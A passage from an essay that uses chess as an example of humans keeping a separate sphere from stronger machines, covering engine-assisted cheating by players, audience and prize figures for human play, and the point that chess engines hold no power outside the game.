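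Chess engines have also made cheating easy. In 2019 officials caught the grandmaster Igors Rausis using a phone in a toilet during a tournament in Strasbourg. Chess.com estimated in 2022 that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat, which is up to 140,000 people out of 100 million. Keeping engines out of human games takes scanners at tournaments and constant statistical checks online.

Far more people still watch humans play chess than watch programs play one another online, though the programs play at a much higher standard. The 2024 world championship match had a prize fund of $2.5 million, even though a free program on a phone would have beaten both players. Netflix counted 62 million households that watched at least part of *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a fictional player, in its first four weeks. In 2020 a tournament for internet celebrities, most of them beginners, was for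 a time the most-watched stream on Twitch.

Chess is a good example of separate spheres. People set the rules, can check every game and receive the prizes, and the arrangement has lasted almost thirty years even as engines have become much stronger. Chess also supports the Copernican view, since players didn't have to believe that human chess was better in some hidden way.

Hardly anyone outside chess has ever needed a good chess move. Sponsors pay to see people compete, so a stronger machine doesn't replace the players. A chess federation can ban engines without harming anyone, but a hospital that banned a better diagnostic program would harm its patients.

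Chess engines also have no power outside chess. They own nothing, and nobody has to obey them. Losing to one doesn't threaten a player's home or give the engine any say in how her city is governed.
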